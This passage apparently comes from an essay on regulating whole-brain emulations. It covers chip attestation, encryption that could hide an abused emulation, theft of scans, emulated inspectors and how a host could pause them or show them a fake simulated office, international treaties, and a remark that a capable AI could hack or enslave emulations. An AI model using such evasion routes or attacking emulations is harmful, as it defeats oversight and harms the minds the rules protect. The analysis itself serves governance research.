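They also suggest, less firmly, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer because more emulations would exist at the start. A larger starting population would make it harder for one lineage to get far ahead. But it would also be harder to screen carefully, and nobody would know how to repair the emulations that went wrong.

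### What an inspector can see

An inspector who finds a large computer has to look at its software, or trust a report about it, to learn what is running. From outside, a data centre full of emulations might look just like one that runs chatbots, because both use the same processors and about the same amount of electricity.

Some current processors can produce a report of the software they are running. They calculate a fingerprint of the software and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. A regulator can compare the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, and a manufacturer could design chips that run only those programs. An owner who broke into the chip could forge the report, but that takes skill and equipment that most abusers don't have. The list would also give the regulator power over every kind of software, which many people would resist for good reasons.

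The same chips can keep data in memory encrypted so that the data centre's operator can't read it. That would protect an emulation from a nosy or cruel operator, but a customer could also rent a machine and run a stolen emulation on it, hidden from the operator.

Homomorphic encryption could hide her even better. It lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a cloud company could run an emulation without being able to tell. At present this makes calculations at least thousands of times slower. A slowdown of 10,000 would raise an emulation's needs from 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second to 10<sup>22</sup>, and the large machine in the first table could run her at only a tenth of human speed. The method is therefore no use to an ordinary abuser today, but running it will also get cheaper. Governments could ban it on very large computers while leaving it legal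 for small jobs such as processing medical records.

### Keeping scans out of thieves' hands

An abuser with a large enough computer still needs an uploaded person to run on it. Gizmodo suggested that people might bootleg digital minds as they once bootlegged music. A thief might not run the stolen copy, and could instead threaten to torture it unless the copied person's family paid a ransom.

A stored scan is fairly easy to protect. The custodian encrypts it and splits the key among holders in five countries, so that any three parts can rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but parabolas through only two of them can cross the axis at any height. A thief would have to corrupt holders in three countries, or break in while the parts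 were together.

An emulation is harder to protect once it is running, because the computer needs to use its data. But copying its 1,300–2,600 terabytes takes more than a day over a very fast line. If the data centre had only a one-gigabit connection to the outside world, copying would take four to eight months, and someone might notice. An employee could steal the emulation much faster by loading it onto 44 to 87 large hard drives and driving away. Guards should therefore search vehicles as well as watch the network, and no employee should be able to copy an emulation alone.

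Security research on emulations has barely begun. One attempt, Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations*, is by a newsletter writer whose main aim is to prevent "hell simulations". It assumes that the mathematics used to secure ordinary computing will also work for emulations. That seems reasonable, but ordinary computing isn't very secure. A contributor to the science fiction forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* says that a highly competent AI not based on a human brain could probably hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily. If such AIs are developed before emulations, defenders will need to use them too.

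Whether emulation software should be public also depends on how secure computers can be made. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make the technology safer if computers can be kept secure, presumably because more people could check the software and no single group would control it. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole a scan would already have the program to run it. They tentatively favour open research and free software, which may be right, but this doesn't justify publishing anyone's scan.

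A leaked scan could circulate forever. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) discusses a short story by qntm, written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan. In the story, people share the scan and experiment on it without the permission of the man who was scanned. He goes to court, loses, and becomes the most widely copied human mind in the world. By the article's fictional date, his copies have together lived more than 152 billion subjective years, or about 1.9 billion lifetimes of 80 years.

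The fictional story takes its title from a real photograph. In 1973, researchers in California scanned a *Playboy* picture of a model named Lena to test their image software. Other engineers copied the file and used it as a standard test image for decades. She later asked them to stop, but the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional body, did not start refusing papers that used it until 2024. If a profession takes half a century to retire one photograph, a court order to delete a leaked person will not reach every copy. The law can still make running those copies a serious crime, which would at least keep honest companies from employing them.

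### Inspectors who are emulations

Human inspectors are far too slow to protect emulations that run at high speed. If inspectors check a random 1 per cent of licensed computers every day, an abuser has a 37 per cent chance of escaping inspection for 100 days. In that time, a victim running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 274 years.

Shulman thought that enforcing regulations on emulations might be difficult without emulated police officers. These officers could run as fast as the people they protect and live on the same computer, so they could respond to abuse without waiting for an outside inspection. They would use little of a large data centre's hardware, since a team of four among 1,000 emulations running at the same speed would take up about 0.4 per cent of it.

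Shulman's joint teams, made up of copies from two lineages that distrust each other, could do the same work across borders. He would run each team inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. A government that would not let a foreign officer into its data centres might accept an inspector who returns to a saved state afterwards and can report only whether she found a crime.

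The weak point is the computer that the inspectors run on. Whoever controls it can pause them, or show them a peaceful simulated office while the abuse goes on elsewhere in the building. Open-source code lets everyone check what the program should do, but not whether the machine is running it. The inspectors would have to bring their own sealed computer and connect it to the host's hardware at points the host doesn't choose.

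Emulated inspectors would also be little help against someone secretly abusing a single emulation on a home computer. The computer may not have the capacity to run even one inspector, and regulators would have no record of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq also had a secret weapons programme. To find hidden emulations, agencies would need the methods they use against other secret crimes, including informers, undercover buyers and hardware sales records.

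The inspectors also need protection, because some would spend their working lives watching torture. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to human moderators who said the images they had to view had damaged their mental health. Returning inspectors to a saved state would erase the memory, but it would also end a short life every time, which the rules on copying would normally forbid. Longer postings with ordinary rest would be kinder, though inspectors would then remember any military secrets they had seen. They could live in sealed communities until those secrets were out of date.

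### The same tool in a tyrant's hands

At the end of the 1980s, the East German secret police had about one employee or informer for every 60 residents. A tyrant with Shulman's emulated police could have one officer for every resident. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that thought police, torture and mind control would be much more effective in a virtual world than in the physical one. Emulated police might be able to read a prisoner's thoughts directly, instead of having to guess them as human police do.

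Hanson thought societies of emulations could use less drastic methods. He argued on Overcoming Bias that emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and that extending an existing system to dealings within a lineage would take little extra effort. He also warned that even minds with identical values may coordinate badly. On his view, a government doesn't need a police force of perfectly loyal copies. But even ordinary property rights can't protect an emulation locked in a private computer unless an officer can get access to it.

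Shulman's idea of restricted messages could keep the inspectors from becoming secret police. If an inspector can send only one of a few fixed messages, such as "unlicensed copy", "severe suffering" or "inspection blocked", she cannot report that someone criticised the government. A tyrant could still add a message, so changing the list should require several countries' consent, and no country should be able to staff a team alone. Inspectors should be able to pause an emulation that is in pain, but only a court should be able to order a search of anyone's thoughts.

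These safeguards work only while the countries remain rivals. If their governments collude, the joint teams become a worldwide secret police. That danger is smaller if independent groups, including emulations who don't work for a government, can also put members on the teams.

### Computers in other countries

A country that outlaws the abuse of emulations can still buy the work of abused emulations abroad, because a legal brief written by an enslaved emulation would look like any other. Since 2022, the United States has presumed that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labour and has barred them unless the importer proves otherwise. Countries could treat emulated labour the same way and buy it only from data centres that admit inspectors. This rule would be easier to enforce against large suppliers than against a freelancer who claims to be human.

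Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows the limits of acting alone. Its navy freed about 150,000 people from slave ships, but traders shipped roughly three million more across the Atlantic after 1807. The traffic to Brazil stopped only when Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850. Similarly, a country could catch some smuggled scans at its border, but the trade would continue as long as buyers could run them openly elsewhere.

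A treaty would need to allow many more inspections than is usual. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, or one about every 20 days. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 55 years between visits. Permanent joint teams would solve this, but only if governments agreed to host them.

Governments might refuse the rules because they are expensive. Slower growth matters far more if economies double every few weeks, as Shulman thought they might. Suppose an economy without the rules doubles every four weeks and one with them doubles every five. If they start out equal, the one without the rules is six times larger after a year, because 2<sup>13</sup> / 2<sup>10.4</sup> ≈ 6. If the doubling times were 15 and 18.75 years, which is the same proportional difference, it would be only about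 1 per cent larger after a year.

A country that fell behind might drop its rules to avoid defeat. If it didn't, the leading country could disarm it or impose values on it. Shulman concluded that ruthless societies would tend to prevail unless some form of global governance could control the competition. He thought emulations would probably try to create such governance if they could, and that joint monitoring teams might eventually grow into a world government by adding more lineages.

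He also thought it best to solve the problem before competing groups spread into space. After that, nobody could bring them back under one authority, and they might use almost everything they found to travel faster, with nothing left for lives worth living.

His argument is strong if economies grow that fast. But a world government might have terrible values, and nobody could escape or outgrow it. A narrower treaty seems safer as a first step. It would ban torture and unlicensed copies, give joint inspectors access everywhere, and leave other laws to each country. Competition would still push wages down, so countries that wanted endowments or limits on copying would have to agree on those terms among themselves and restrict trade with the rest.

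### Whether the careful side can win

Competition would come from people who build other kinds of minds, as well as from people who mistreat emulations. In the earlier example of two rivals, the one using only uploaded humans might lose to the one building stranger and more capable minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it may help people to build safe AI. If she is right, rules that protect only emulations would soon cover very few of the minds that exist.

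Wyeth suggested several ways the careful side could win. One is to close down reckless companies, which could work inside one country but needs the treaty when the company is foreign. Another is decisive action by a small team of early emulations, which needs no treaty, but everyone would have to trust the team. He also suggested that companies might lose much of their power, and that emulations might coordinate better once they were more intelligent. Neither is a plan yet, and greater intelligence would also help cartels and conspirators.

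His most promising suggestion combines safe self-improvement with a modest initial lead for the careful side. Most companies would then adopt reasonable standards and come to control most of the resources. How long the lead lasts depends on how much the standards slow growth. Suppose the careful side begins with nine times the resources of its ruthless rival. If its economy doubles every five weeks and the rival's every four, the rival catches up after about 63 weeks. If the standards make its doubling time only 1 per cent longer than the rival's, the lead lasts almost 25 years.

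Cheap protection is therefore worth far more than strict protection that only a few countries will accept. A rule against torture should cost employers almost nothing if Hanson is right that pain motivates skilled workers poorly. Inspection teams also look inexpensive if they need less than 1 per cent of the hardware. Endowments and limits on copying would cost much more, and a government in a close race would be most tempted to abandon those rules.
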